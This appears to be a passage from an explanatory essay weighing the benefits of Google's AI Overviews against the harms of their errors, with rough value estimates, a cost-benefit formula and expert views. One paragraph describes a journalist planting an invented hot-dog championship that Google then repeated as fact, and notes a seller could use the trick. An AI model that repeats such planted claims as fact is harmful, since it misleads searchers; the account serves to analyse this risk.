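A count of errors leaves out everything that people learn or save when the answer is right. If half of Google's searches produce an Overview and Oumi's rates apply, then each year there are 225 billion wrong Overviews and about 2,275 billion right ones. Imagine that a right one saves the reader ten seconds, and that an hour of the reader's time is worth $15. Each right Overview is then worth about 4 cents, and all of them together about $95 billion a year. Wrong Overviews would cancel this out if they cost an average of

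95 billion / 225 billion ≈ 42 cents.

The ten-second figure is as much a guess as any figure for the cost of an error. Google's critics can reach a large total by multiplying a small loss per answer by an enormous number of searches, and Google can do the same with a small gain. An average loss of 30 cents per wrong Overview would come to more than $67 billion a year. Neither total means much unless someone has measured the average loss or gain per answer.

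Right answers that people would not otherwise have found are worth more than saved seconds. Let *f* be the share of answers that are false, *n* the share of right answers that tell people something they would not have found out otherwise, and *m* the share of false answers that mislead people who would otherwise have known better. If such a right answer is worth *b* and such an error costs *c*, AI does more good than harm when

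(1 − f) × n × b > f × m × c.

We can set *f* at 6%, the share of voting answers with an error that could mislead a voter, and *m* at 30%, which is close to what Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment implies. If *n* is 20%, the losses outweigh the gains only when an error does more than about ten times as much harm as a new right answer does good. If *n* is only 2%, because people would have found nearly all the right answers anyway, an error needs to do only about as much harm as a new right answer does good. So whether AI does more harm than good depends heavily on what people would have done without it.

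People who can't afford a doctor or lawyer may have no source of advice other than a chatbot, which makes *n* large. They also have nobody to catch its mistakes, which makes errors more harmful. The people who benefit most from AI answers may therefore also be harmed most by false ones, so an estimate of harm by education would be misleading if it left out the benefits.

Averages also depend on rare disasters. If one in 1,000 adopted errors costs $10,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average cost is $10 per error. But a study of 500 adopted errors would have a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including no disasters, and its estimate of the average would then be zero. This is one reason case reports remain useful.

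Workday's *The Copy/Paste Economy* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the time AI was supposed to save at work goes on reviewing, fixing and reworking its output, which it calls the "Productivity Tax". If the figure is right, employees still had a net gain of six hours for every ten that AI should have saved, although Workday, which sells business software, presents the finding as a problem. That gain doesn't account for errors employees missed, and one serious mistake in a contract could use up many weeks of savings.

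### Large harm or small?

People disagree about how bad the same test results are. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the scale should worry people more than the accuracy rate, and called the result misinformation on an industrial scale. But Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) remarks that 91% doesn't seem very inaccurate. The rate helps someone decide whether to check an answer, but a company or regulator deciding how much to spend on preventing errors needs to know the total number of them, because a fix that removes one error in ten is worth far more in a product with billions of users than in a small one.

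The harm could also be large because of where the errors appear. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, worries most about health searches and thinks Google should at least move the summaries to a separate tab. Because the summaries appear at the top of the page, a single false source can also reach many people. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post about winning an invented hot-dog-eating championship, and a day later Google was presenting the victory as fact. Google replied that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't really make and that its systems block the overwhelming majority of spam. That is a fair response to this example, but a dishonest seller could use the same trick to promote an obscure product, since few other pages would contradict the claim.

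The totals above leave out some possible harms. If people learn that fluent answers are sometimes false, and find that the linked pages often don't support them, they may begin to doubt true information as well. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asks how anyone can know that an answer is true when they can't check it. Publishers may suffer too. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports that 68% of US Google searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, up from 60% in 2024. If sites that publish reliable information lose their income and close, even people who never read AI answers will have fewer places to look things up.

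This argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for its last steps. Many searches already ended without a click before Overviews were common, and the figures don't show how many reliable sites have closed. More doubt could be useful, given how readily people accept wrong answers in experiments. But doubt is harmful if people apply it equally to true and false answers, as the Estonian students seemed to do after their short lesson on ChatGPT.

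People who think the harm is small or manageable point out that the companies tell users to check answers. Pratik Verma, whose company Okahu helps people understand AI systems, considers Google's summaries about as accurate as any leading AI system and advises checking every answer against another source. Olivier Toubia of Columbia Business School puts part of the blame on users, who know that some answers are wrong but assume that theirs will be right. But a warning does little for people who don't act on it, and in Pew Research Center's browsing records, users clicked on a link in the summary only 1% of the time.

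Google rejects Oumi's test as unlike real searches, an objection that Sap calls "somewhat valid". Bader answers that Google has published no comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own. Google is in the best position to settle the matter, because it could hide Overviews from a random sample of users and later ask them, and others who made the same searches, a question that the search should have answered. The difference between the groups would reflect both the right answers people gained from Overviews and the errors they picked up. If Google also recorded users' education, the results would show which education levels gained and which lost.
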